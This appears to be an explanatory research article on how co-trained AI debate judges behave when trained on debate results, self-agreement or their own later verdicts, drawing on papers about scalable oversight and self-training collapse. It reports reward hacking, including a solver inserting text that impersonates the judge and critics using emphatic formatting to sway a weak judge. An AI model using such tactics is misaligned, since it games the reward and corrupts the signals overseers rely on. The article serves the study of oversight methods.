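# Training an AI judge on debate results, on its own agreement or on its own later verdicts

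## What a debate judge does and what it can be trained on

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two AI models, the debaters, argue over the answer to a question. A judge, either a person or another model, reads the argument and gives a verdict, which serves as the debaters' reward in training. Debate is part of scalable oversight, the area of AI safety research on supervising systems that know more or reason better than their supervisors.

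Most experiments use a frozen judge, one whose parameters stay the same while the debaters train. A co-trained judge changes along with the debaters, so its developers have to decide what it should learn from. Sometimes they have the ground truth, the correct answer known independently of the judge and the debaters. But debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows, and human verdicts are slow and expensive to collect. That leaves the debate results, the judge's agreement with itself and its later verdicts. A signal computed only from the outputs of the judge and debaters being trained is self-referential, and it is far from obvious that such a signal keeps a judge accurate.

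### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two debaters see a question and each states an answer. The two answers may be the same. The debaters then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and names a winner, following an instruction such as to pick whichever debater said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, and each debater trains to raise its own chance of winning. After training, a user can take a debater's opening answer and skip the debate.

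"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debaters follow one line of argument down to a statement the judge can assess, so the judge never has to compare every fact about both places. A debater who abandons that line loses.

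The hope that honest play wins depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. If the claim holds, Irving and colleagues expect both debaters to tell the truth as convincingly as they can at any Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. They treated the claim as something to test empirically for each kind of question and judge.

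They also offered a theoretical argument by analogy. Replace the human judge with a procedure $H$ that runs in polynomial time, which roughly means quickly. If one player submits an answer $x$ to question $q$ and $H$ checks it, the system can solve the problems in the class NP, those whose solutions are easy to verify. If two players alternate, the outcome of optimal play is the truth value of

$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots)$$

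With a polynomial number of turns, debate covers PSPACE, the much larger class of problems that a computer can solve with limited memory but possibly a very long time. The theorem guarantees that each such problem has some judge under which optimal play gives the right answer. It does not guarantee this for every judge, and the judge $H$ stays the same however strong the players become.

The same holds in their comparison with AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned Go by playing against itself. A novice cannot tell whether a master's move is good, but can watch two masters play the game out and count the score. In Go, the rules take the judge's place, and a player cannot change the count by persuasion.

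Irving and colleagues first tested debate on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole image and argued for different digits by revealing one pixel at a time. The judge, a small image classifier, saw only the revealed pixels. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels, while the honest debater won on 88.9% of images when the debaters chose the six pixels. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The researchers trained the judge beforehand and then froze it. They wrote that training the judge jointly with the debaters would be a particularly bad test of debate, because it assumes knowledge of the truth at game time, which debate is supposed to do without.

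They did foresee using a trained model as the judge. Because human time is expensive, a model could learn to predict human verdicts and decide most debates. Developers could measure how well its verdicts match people's by having both judge the same debate.

### Reward hacking against a frozen judge

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards the outputs that earned more. Reward hacking happens when the model finds ways to earn the reward without doing the task. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes reward hacking of programs that check answers as optimizing for what the checker accepts instead of the intended objective.

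An AI judge invites reward hacking more than an answer key does, but developers have strong reasons to use an AI judge. A test suite can confirm that code runs but not that it is maintainable, and nobody can quickly grade an agent's transcript millions of tokens long. Brown-Cohen and Kenton give these reasons in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post for Google DeepMind's alignment blog, and expect present models to supply the reward for training their successors. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

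The post accompanies a paper with the same title, in which Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller and weaker Google model, which they kept frozen. The judge solved about 66% of the problems on its own. The stronger model started slightly below that and soon passed it. The team used the correct answers only for measurement, so the experiment imitates a case where no answers exist but still shows when the judge is wrong.

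In the baseline, a solver wrote a solution and the judge decided whether its final answer was correct. In the debate version, a critic argued against the solution before the judge decided. One model played both solver and critic and learned from both roles. The team sampled the judge eight times on each transcript and rewarded each player with its share of the votes, so if six votes favoured the solver, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. A comparison run rewarded the solver directly for matching the correct answer.

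To track the agreement between judge and truth, the team used the Matthews correlation coefficient,

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{b - a r}{\sqrt{a(1-a)\, r(1-r)}}$$

where $a$ is the share of answers that the judge accepted, $r$ the share that were right, and $b$ the share that were right and that the judge also accepted. The product $ar$ is the overlap that chance alone would give. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information about correctness.

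In the baseline this coefficient fell steadily. The solver's reward kept climbing while its accuracy on held-out problems rose, peaked and then dropped. The transcripts show that the solver gained reward by inserting commentary that impersonated the judge, or the critic that a debate would have had. About 90% of its solutions contained such commentary by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, although its parameters never changed.

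With a critic present, the judge's agreement with the truth lasted much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak after reaching it. Peak accuracy on held-out problems was about 72.6% for the baseline, 74.7% for debate and 77.3% for training on the correct answers, so debate closed roughly 45% of the gap between the other two. The two-point gain is small, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics are somewhat overconfident because they treat several attempts at one problem as independent. They put more weight on the plateau. A developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy peaks and so cannot stop training there. The debate runs also used a learning rate four times lower and spent only half of each batch on the solver, which may explain some of the delay in hacking but would not easily explain the higher peak.

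The result depended on limiting the length of critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, critiques grew longer until the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long critiques, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. The team therefore capped critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized any excess. Even then, Brown-Cohen and Kenton found critiques with bold type, capital letters and emphatic claims that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. The cap may also cut off the explanation of a subtle error. The team concludes that, with current models, hacking the judge is the default outcome of debate training unless developers constrain the players.

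The players' instructions had little effect compared with the reward. Late in training, a critic told to confirm correct solutions rarely did so. A solver told to give wrong answers went back to solving the problems, and its accuracy peaked at about the usual level. The judge's verdicts, including its mistaken ones, shaped how the models behaved.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton hypothesize that strong optimization against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless something in the training process prevents it. Debate is one way to prevent it. Another is to correct the judge as exploits appear, which Kenton and colleagues call online reward-model updating. They think debate is more likely to keep working as models grow stronger, because it uses the stronger model's own abilities to help the judge, but they did not test the two methods against each other.

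A side experiment in the paper shows how a frozen judge can hold back training. The team froze the solver and trained only the other player, using the correct answers. The player learned reasonably well to say whether a solution was right, in effect acting as a trained judge. But it improved only slowly when it had to convince the frozen judge of the right verdict. The team suspects that the judge was too noisy or too hard to sway. A judge trained along with the players might have been easier to persuade of the truth, though perhaps also of errors.

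Without training for the task, AI judges don't reliably become more accurate after reading a debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people and weaker AI models answer questions about little-known scientific and technological developments before and after reading a debate. The human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. These tests involved no training, so they don't show how training would affect the judges.

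### How developers have trained debate judges

Two projects trained a language model as a debate judge before the Google DeepMind work, and both gave it information from outside the game.

Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, reported an experiment at Anthropic using QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments, in which a program marked whether each quotation came from the text. A debater wrote one argument for each of two possible answers without seeing the opposing argument, and its reward was the margin by which the judge preferred its side. The judge was then co-trained on a fraction of the training questions, using supervised learning to predict the known correct answer from the question and the arguments.

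After 50 steps, the judge's accuracy on 500 held-out questions had risen from 73.1% to 77.7%. A "blind" judge, trained on the same questions without the arguments, stayed near 67%, so the gain came from reading debates better rather than from memorizing answers. Stronger debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate. The planned next stage was to move to a new task, keep training the debaters and freeze the judge.

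In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on the same programme, Bowman (2023) explained the strategy of training judges extensively in areas where people can check the answers, then having them rule on harder questions where people cannot. He said it was a big open question whether the skill carries over. He also worried that judges might have blind spots that no amount of correction would remove.

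A year later, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) used human verdicts instead. OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo made a poor judge without further training. Its stated probabilities were overconfident, and when a single model argued for an answer with no opponent, the judge agreed 72% of the time, although the assigned answer was right only half the time. The researchers therefore fine-tuned it on human judgments from earlier experiments, covering 851 debate transcripts and 760 transcripts of such one-sided arguments. Roughly 10% of those judgments may have been wrong. The researchers cut some one-sided transcripts to the first speech but had no verdict from that point, so they used the human judge's later verdict, given after the third speech, as the training label.

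They then froze the judge and trained debaters, built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, to win its approval. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points as the debaters improved, even though it never trained on their transcripts. Training a lone advocate to persuade it brought no such gain. The debaters' win rates under the trained judge also had a correlation of 0.98 with their win rates under an untrained GPT-4o, a judge they had never faced, compared with 0.51 for the lone advocates. The debaters seem to have learned less about the quirks of one particular judge than the lone advocates did.

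### Signals for a co-trained judge

For AI judges that compare two responses, outside debate as well as in it, the usual recipe resembles Anthropic's in 2023. According to *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026), the dominant method gives the judge a reward of 1 when its verdict $c$ matches a known preference label $c^\star$ and 0 when it does not:

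$$R = \mathbf{1}[c = c^\star]$$

The label can come from people or from an answer key. Without either, training needs a substitute for $c^\star$. The game offers three, all based on the models' own outputs. If the truth changed but those outputs did not, the substitutes would stay the same, so there is reason to doubt that any of them can tie a judge's verdicts to the truth.

- Debate results: the judge learns to favour whichever side won, much as *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) took a debate's majority vote as the correct answer, although there the vote trained the answering models and not a judge.
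- Self-agreement: the judge earns reward for giving the same verdict when the presentation of a case changes, as in the last training stage of *FairJudge* (2026), which rewards judgments that stay stable across evaluation settings.
- Later verdicts: the judge's early estimate moves towards the verdict it reaches once it has heard more of the argument, a variant of the proposal in *AI safety via market making*, where a model learns to predict the verdict at the end of the argument but a human gives that verdict.

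## Why a signal made from the judge's own verdicts cannot pick out the truth

Debate results, self-agreement and later verdicts compare different outputs, but one argument covers all three. It rests on two definitions. Let $o$ stand for everything the judge and debaters produce during training, including the verdicts and the probabilities behind them. Let $w$ stand for the facts that the questions are about. A self-referential signal $S$ depends on $o$ alone, so that

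$$S(o, w) = S(o, w') \quad \text{for all } o, w, w'$$

An anchor is any input to training that would change if the truth changed while the models' outputs stayed the same. An answer key is an anchor, and so is a person who looks up the answer, even if they sometimes make mistakes, because they would usually report something else if the facts were different. A second verdict from the judge is not an anchor, because it is part of the outputs $o$.

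*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes rewards that a language model generates by itself from rewards that come from outside it, such as the result of running a program. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which normally requires an answer key or a test. The models in the study learn mathematics without either, often by earning reward for matching their own most frequent answer. Most of the evidence on self-referential signals comes from this kind of training, so applying it to a debate judge is an inference.

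The argument has four premises:

1. The signal depends only on the outputs of the models in training.
2. If the truth were different and the outputs were the same, the signal would therefore be the same.
3. Many patterns of verdicts satisfy the signal perfectly, and most of them contain errors.
4. Which pattern the judge reaches depends on where it starts and on what it learns most easily.

If the judge ends up accurate, that must be because of its starting point or what was easy to learn, since the signal would have rewarded an inaccurate pattern just as much.

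### Two worlds with the same loss

Suppose a judge rules on four claims about a piece of software. It hears the debate on each claim twice, with the debaters in a different order, and each time estimates the probability that the claim is true.

| Claim | First estimate | Estimate with debaters swapped | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program leaks memory | 0.9 | 0.8 | true | false |
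| The program does not leak memory | 0.2 | 0.1 | false | true |
| The patch fixes the crash | 0.8 | 0.8 | true | false |
| The patch does not fix the crash | 0.1 | 0.3 | false | true |

In world 1 the judge is right about all four claims, and in world 2 it is wrong about all four. If training rewards self-agreement, the loss could be the average squared difference between the two estimates:

$$\frac{0.1^2 + 0.1^2 + 0^2 + 0.2^2}{4} = 0.015$$

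The loss is 0.015 in both worlds. If the first column of estimates came from the middle of a debate and the second from the end, a judge training on its later verdicts would also have this loss in both worlds.

Now suppose the judge learns from debate results. The side it finds more likely wins, so its training targets are true, false, true and false. A common loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the judge gave to the target. For the first estimates, the loss is again the same in both worlds, 0.16. If the targets were the true answers instead, the loss would be 0.16 in world 1 and 1.96 in world 2.

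The loss is the same function of the judge's parameters in both worlds, so the update is too. The judge therefore enters the next round with the same parameters, and as long as the debaters write the same arguments, the two training runs stay identical. Both runs end with the same judge, which is always right in one world and always wrong in the other.

World 2 only has to be a situation that the developers cannot rule out. An arithmetic claim has the same truth value in every possible world, but developers who cannot work it out are in the same position as developers who cannot run the program.

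*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) makes a related argument about supervisors who see only a model's text. A model that knows the answer and reports it produces fluent, confident text, and so does a model that doesn't know and invents something plausible. The paper's inspiration is a 1985 proof by Fischer, Lynch and Paterson about networks of computers, which relies on the impossibility of telling a crashed machine from a slow one.

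### Evidence inside the transcript

The example assumes that the debaters write the same arguments in both worlds. Their arguments would differ if one of them could run the program and paste in the result. Debate is supposed to bring out such evidence, so a transcript can contain more than unsupported text. In Anthropic's 2023 experiment, for instance, software checked the debaters' quotations against the story. Its marks would have been different if the story had been different, so they are an anchor by the definition above.

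The judge sees marks showing which quotations passed the check, but its reward still depends only on verdicts. Suppose one judge always rules for the side whose quotations passed, and another always rules for the side whose quotations failed. Neither judge's verdict changes when the debaters swap places, so each gets full reward for self-agreement. Each also agrees perfectly with the results of debates it decided itself. The marks keep the judge accurate while it uses them properly, but the signal doesn't correct it if it stops.

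The same applies to steps that the judge can check without help, such as a short calculation. If the judge does the calculation and bases its verdict on the result, the verdict depends on the truth. Rewarding self-agreement does not strengthen that dependence, because a judge that skips the calculation and always gives the same verdict scores at least as well.

The judge's reward therefore depends only on the models' outputs, as the argument assumes, though some of what the judge sees does not. Developers could build the check into the reward, for example by making a debater lose whenever its quotation fails. The signal would then no longer be self-referential.

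### Many patterns satisfy the signal

There are sixteen possible patterns of true-or-false answers to the four claims. A judge that gives any one of these patterns with complete certainty, whichever debater speaks first, has zero loss on all three signals. Contrast-consistent search requires opposite verdicts on a claim and its denial, which cuts the sixteen patterns to four. One of those is correct in world 1 and another in world 2. With 20 unrelated yes-or-no questions, the same requirement leaves more than a million patterns, and only one is correct on every question.

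Some of these patterns ignore the question. *Consistency as Inductive Bias* (2026), a paper on answering questions about images, considers rewarding a model for giving the same answer to two versions of an image. A model that gives one fixed answer to everything would earn the maximum reward. The paper's method avoids this by giving the reward only when both answers are correct, which requires an anchor.

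In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, to match the majority of its own 32 attempts at each problem. When the model trained on about 17,000 competition problems, its accuracy on separate tests at first rose about as fast as when training with an answer key. Accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, then fell while the reward jumped. By the end, the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same answer to every problem.

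Each signal does exclude some bad patterns. A judge that always sides with the first speaker contradicts itself when the debaters swap places, so training for self-agreement would penalize the habit, while training on debate results would not. But training for self-agreement would not penalize errors that the judge makes every time.

Such errors are common even in strong models. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, asked GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance exam questions and questions about financial tables. They varied each question in up to ten ways, for example by reordering the options, rewording the question or translating it. The models were answering questions, not judging debates. Of the wrong answers, 60% scored at least 0.8 on a consistency scale from 0 to 1, and in 77.7% of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant.

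A panel of different models would not remove the problem, because the two models made the same consistent errors about 3.5 times as often as they would have if their mistakes were independent. Consistency was still informative, since inconsistent answers had about eight times the odds of being wrong. By the paper's estimate, keeping only the consistent answers cut the error rate by about a third. A judge trained for self-agreement may therefore begin with a signal that correlates with the truth. But the errors it makes consistently already earn full reward, so the signal gives it no incentive to correct them.

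### How the starting point decides the outcome

He and colleagues worked out what majority-vote training does to a single question. Suppose the model gives its most frequent answer with probability $p$, and let $\beta$ set how strongly training penalizes departures from the current model. If the reward stayed fixed and training ran until it settled, the probability would become

$$p' = \frac{p\, e^{1/\beta}}{p\, e^{1/\beta} + (1 - p)}$$

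Take a judge that calls a claim true 60% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the formula would raise that probability to 80%, then 92%, then 97%, whether or not the claim is true. Real training takes smaller steps in the same direction. He et al. proved that the model converges on its initial majority answer if that majority never changes and every step makes it more likely.

They also trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, rewarding it for confidence in its own answers. On 22 problems the model became surer of the answer it began with, right or wrong. On the other three, its answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once.

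Encouraging variety can keep a right minority answer among the samples, but it cannot lift that answer above a wrong majority if the encouragement treats all answers alike. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, proved that such encouragement preserves the order of the answers' probabilities when rewards depend only on how many samples gave each answer. In one version they analysed, training also pulls the model towards giving all answers equally often. With ten possible answers, a pull weaker than 0.1 lets one answer take over, almost always the one that was most probable at the start. A pull above about 0.28 leaves all ten equally likely. Between those values, the outcome depends on the starting probabilities.

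A judge choosing between two verdicts is more likely to be rewarded wrongly for matching the majority than a model solving problems with many possible answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on faulty rewards, reports one case where only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start of training, yet 92% of the rewards were. Wrong answers to such problems differ from each other, so most of them fail to match a wrong majority and correctly earn nothing. With only two verdicts, all wrong verdicts are the same, so when the majority is wrong, each vote for the wrong side earns reward and each vote for the right side earns none. The share of correct rewards then falls to the share of correct majorities.

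The other factor is what the model learns most easily. He and colleagues compared five rewards that a model can compute from its own outputs. Rewarding the product of all the words' probabilities led to very short answers, because every extra word lowers the product. Rewarding low average uncertainty led to repetitive text, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict. Both shortcuts were easier to learn than mathematics. A debate judge might similarly learn to give one fixed verdict or to prefer longer arguments, though no experiment here tested a judge.

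### What the judge knows before training

By definition, nothing in a self-referential signal favours the truth, but a particular judge trained on one could still easily end up right.

Suppose a judge faces ten claims. On seven of them it gives the right verdict 60% of the time, and on the other three 40% of the time, for an average accuracy of 54%. If majority-vote training makes it always give its more frequent verdict on each claim, its accuracy rises to 70%. The signal contained no information about the truth, and the judge improved because it was already right more often than not on most claims. More of this training cannot raise its accuracy above 70%, because the judge now always gives the wrong verdict on the other three claims.

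Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer the most developed case for expecting a good outcome. They argue that models can improve without feedback because the supervision is already in the pretrained model, which has learned from a vast amount of human text. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that a starting model gives to the whole set, reading one answer after another. A set scores well when each answer is predictable from the others. They prove that, among methods that favour answers easy to compress under some starting model, the best worst-case guarantee comes from using the starting model closest to the process that generates the true answers. In practice, this starting model is a pretrained language model.

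The theorem concerns a lower bound on accuracy, and Qiu and colleagues caution that the method with the best bound need not perform best on typical problems. The setting also includes some labelled examples. Qiu and colleagues describe debate as an exact case of their theory, but in their version two sides revise their arguments in turn without a judge, so the theory supports a co-trained judge only by analogy.

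Their small-scale experiments support this. A 0.6-billion-parameter model assessed solutions that GPT-5 had written to hard mathematics problems, some honest and some deliberately misleading. When the small model rated solutions one by one, it gave the misleading ones higher scores, but a measure of how well the solutions to related problems predicted one another favoured the honest ones. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet and trained without human labels performed comparably to a version trained with them. Its method searches for labels that a pretrained model can predict from one another, with an added rule that prevents every item from getting the same label.

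In these cases the pretrained model takes the place of an anchor, but not for the questions that matter most in debate. If the text the model learned from does not settle whether a new program leaks memory, the model starts out the same whether the program leaks or not.

Early gains in accuracy can also fade. Qiu and colleagues had a 1-billion-parameter model repeatedly revise its answers to 100 school mathematics questions in light of its other answers. Average accuracy started at 25%. The best round of each run averaged 46%, but accuracy had fallen to 36% after 40 rounds. Some early runs collapsed, so the researchers drew half of the new answers from the model's original state.

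He et al. delayed the decline in majority-vote training by tuning the settings, but even their most stable setup collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% in some 260 steps. The reward kept rising, so developers without ground truth would not have seen the drop.

These studies mostly use small models solving mathematics problems, and how long the gains last varies. In one study in the same survey, a model exploited a frozen scorer based on its own confidence by about step 100, while a scorer that changed along with the model held up for the full 150 steps. Longer runs elsewhere collapsed. Co-training a judge could therefore delay these failures without making its verdicts depend any more on the facts.

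Training on wrong answers can sometimes help a model. He and colleagues trained a model on six problems for which the highest-reward answer was mostly wrong, and it began to solve two other problems that it had previously got wrong. A model uses the same parameters for every question, so training on one question can improve or worsen its answers to others. The calculation for a single question leaves out these effects, so it cannot predict how a judge's overall accuracy will change.

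### The objection to coherence theories of truth

Philosophers have argued over a similar problem for more than a century. Under a coherence theory of truth, a proposition is true if and only if it fits with a specified set of other propositions, for example by mutual support. Under its main rival, the correspondence theory, truth depends on facts outside that set.

Bertrand Russell argued against the coherence theory in *Truth and Falsehood*, a chapter of *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), on the ground that there is no reason to suppose only one coherent body of beliefs is possible. A novelist with enough imagination might invent a past for the world that fits everything people know and still differs from the real past. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* illustrates the objection with two propositions about Jane Austen, that she was hanged for murder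 and that she died in her bed, which cohere with different sets of propositions.

Coherentists reply that truth is coherence with what people actually believe, not with just any set of propositions, and nobody believes the set in which Austen was hanged. In 1989 Ralph Walker objected by asking what makes it true that people believe a given set. If the answer is a further belief, the question repeats, and if it is a plain fact, the theory seems to concede that some truths depend on facts. Defenders answer that they can accept the fact that people hold certain beliefs and still define the truth of every proposition as coherence. Candlish and Damnjanovic, in *The Coherence Theory of Truth*, doubt that the philosophers usually called coherence theorists ever held the view that Russell attacked.

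The coherentist reply has a parallel in training, where the verdicts a judge actually starts with favour one coherent pattern over the rest. This may satisfy a coherentist, who recognizes no further standard, but it is not enough for developers who want to know whether the program leaks memory.

Brand Blanshard argued in 1939 that if truth were correspondence with facts, coherence could not be a test of it, because nothing guarantees that coherent beliefs match reality. Nicholas Rescher answered that coherence can be a good test without being infallible. Russell, too, called it an important test of truth once some truths are known. A judge's agreement with itself is likewise useful evidence when most of its verdicts are already right, but it cannot show whether they are.

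## Training the judge on who won the debate

AlphaZero, the self-taught Go program, contains something like a co-trained judge. Its neural network looks at a position and predicts how the game will end, and the predictions improve as the program plays. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes the training. When a game ends, the final position gets a score $z$ under the rules: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. Training then reduces the error between $z$ and the predictions the network made during the game. If the network predicted a win and the game was lost, training moves that prediction toward a loss.

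*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) points out that self-play could train AlphaZero because it is easy to verify who has won a game of Go. A debate has no score, so the judge decides who won, and a developer who trains the judge on debate results is training it on its own verdicts. A wrong verdict from a frozen judge, such as the one Kenton and colleagues used, misleads only the debaters, but a judge trained on results also learns from its own wrong verdicts.

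In the debate protocols of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the debaters may simulate human judgements while they argue, and may misreport them. The verifier, which applies the rules of the debate, asks actual humans a small, fixed number of questions. The researchers consider these questions necessary for any assurance that trained models decide as people would. Training a judge only on debate results does not include questions to humans.

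### Labels from the side the judge prefers

Take one question on which the judge gives debater A a probability $p$ of being right. After the debate, the label $y$ is 1 if A won and 0 if B won. One way to train a probability is to reduce its Brier score, the squared error $(y-p)^2$. A small step in that direction, with a learning rate of 0.1, moves $p$ a tenth of the way towards the label:

$$p' = p + 0.1\,(y - p)$$

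Suppose the judge awards the debate to whichever side it finds more probable. At $p = 0.6$, A wins and $y = 1$, so $p$ rises to 0.64. A wins the next round as well, and $p$ goes to 0.676, then 0.708, then 0.738. Each step removes a tenth of the remaining distance to 1, so after $t$ steps

$$p_t = 1 - 0.4 \times 0.9^t$$

The probability passes 0.95 at the 20th step and 0.99 at the 36th. From a start of 0.4, the same rule gives 0.36, 0.324 and so on toward 0. Training can reach two fixed points, complete certainty for A and complete certainty for B, depending on whether the judge starts above or below one half. The calculation doesn't use whether A is right, so a judge that starts above one half becomes just as certain of A when B is right.

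### Labels from a sampled verdict

Language models usually sample their outputs, so a judge at 0.6 might name A in six debates out of ten. The label is then 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. From 0.6, the judge moves to 0.64 with probability 0.6 and to 0.54 with probability 0.4, and the average of these is 0.6 again. In general,

$$\mathbb{E}[p' \mid p] = p + 0.1\,(\mathbb{E}[y] - p) = p$$

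The expected change is zero at every step, but single runs do not stay where they started. The product $p(1-p)$ measures how undecided the judge is, and it is zero only when $p$ is 0 or 1. Working out its average after one update gives

$$\mathbb{E}[p'(1-p') \mid p] = 0.99\, p(1-p)$$

so it halves about every 69 steps, and each run drifts towards 0 or 1. The average over all runs is still 0.6, which is only possible if 60% of them end at 1 and 40% at 0. The judge ends up certain of A with a probability equal to its starting value, and again it makes no difference whether A is right.

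Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) proved a similar result in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*. Their model outputs 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. In each round it produces $n$ samples, and $p$ is reset to the share of ones among them. In every run, $p$ ends at 0 or 1, and the chance that it ends at 0 is one minus its starting value. With 100 samples per round, the model's indecision shrinks by an average of 1% a round, the same rate as for the judge above. More samples slow this down, and so does a smaller learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.01, the judge would take about 6,900 steps instead of 69 to lose half its indecision, with the same odds of ending on the wrong side.

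*A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training* (Borkar, 2025) extended the result to far more general models. A model that learns only from its own samples ends up producing a single output, and chance determines which one. If a fixed share of the samples, however small, comes from an outside source, the model's long-run average matches that source.

The endpoints depend partly on the update rule. Gradient descent on the logarithmic loss, which is common for classifiers, changes the log-odds $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ by $0.1(y-p)$ instead of changing $p$ directly. Labels that match the side the judge prefers still drive $p$ to 0 or 1, though more slowly near the ends. With sampled verdicts, the judge never settles permanently, but stays almost certain of one side for long stretches and occasionally switches to the other. This update doesn't use the correct answer either.

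The two kinds of label do affect accuracy differently. Labels from the preferred side make the judge certain of whichever side it already leaned toward, as majority-vote training did for the judge whose accuracy on ten claims rose from 54% to 70%. Sampled labels would leave that judge's expected accuracy at 54%, so a developer who trains on them should expect a judge that is more confident but no more accurate.

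These calculations hold the arguments fixed, but in real training the debaters improve and $p$ changes with what they write. The best case for training on results relies on this change. Irving and colleagues hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie. If so, better debaters would move $p$ towards the right side on most questions, and the labels would then make the judge more confident in the right answers. But the improvement would come from the debaters' arguments, which would also help a frozen judge. If dishonest debaters improved faster than honest ones, the same labels would make the judge more confident in the wrong answers. The judge and debaters could also settle on a convention, such as favouring whoever sounds more certain.

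### Rewards for prediction, decisiveness and balance

A developer could reward the judge for some property of the result rather than for copying it. For example, the judge could earn reward for predicting the winner before the debate ends, giving decisive verdicts, or keeping the game balanced so that neither side wins too often.

Suppose A is right in half of 100 debates. Prediction can be scored as the share of debates in which the judge's early prediction matches its final verdict. Decisiveness can be the average of $|2p-1|$, and balance can be $1-|2w-1|$, where $w$ is the share of debates that A wins. Five simple judges would then earn these rewards:

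| Judge | Accuracy | Prediction | Decisiveness | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right, and certain | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always wrong, and certain | 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always names A, with certainty | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Names A and B in turn, with certainty | 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives each side 0.5 and flips a coin | about 50% | about 0.5 | 0 | about 1 |

A judge that alternates between A and B without reading the debates gets a perfect score on all three, and so does a judge that is always wrong.

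Predicting the winner is a sound training signal when something other than the judge decides who won. In AlphaZero, the rules of the game determine the result that the network predicts. In *AI safety via market making*, one model predicts a human's verdict, and a second model writes text intended to change that prediction as much as possible. A judge that predicts its own verdict can earn the reward by making that verdict predictable.

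Rewarding decisive verdicts has the same effect as labels from the preferred side, since it pushes any $p$ above one half towards 1. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of training methods, states that such rewards are informative only if the model already gives useful probability to good solutions and its confidence correlates with correctness on the training questions. The survey also warns that this training can lead to overconfidence and worse reasoning.

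Balance has a precedent in Go, where White gets extra points for moving second (6.5 under Japanese rules). The players know the number before they start, and the score still decides the game. A judge rewarded for balance, however, has to change its verdicts to create it. If a solver is right 75% of the time, an accurate judge rules for it in 75 of 100 debates and gets a balance reward of only 0.5. The judge would get a reward of 1 if it wrongly ruled against the solver in 25 of those 75 debates.

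### Training runs without an answer key

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Evolve*, trained one 3-billion-parameter model to write questions, answer them and judge the answers. The judge's scores rewarded the other two roles, but the judge's own reward depended only on formatting. It earned 1 for exactly one properly tagged score, 0.5 for more than one and 0 otherwise. A judge that gave every answer full marks would have earned as much as an accurate one. Even so, the model improved by an average of 4.54% across several benchmarks, probably because it could already judge reasonably well, had strict written scoring instructions, and received no reward for departing from them.

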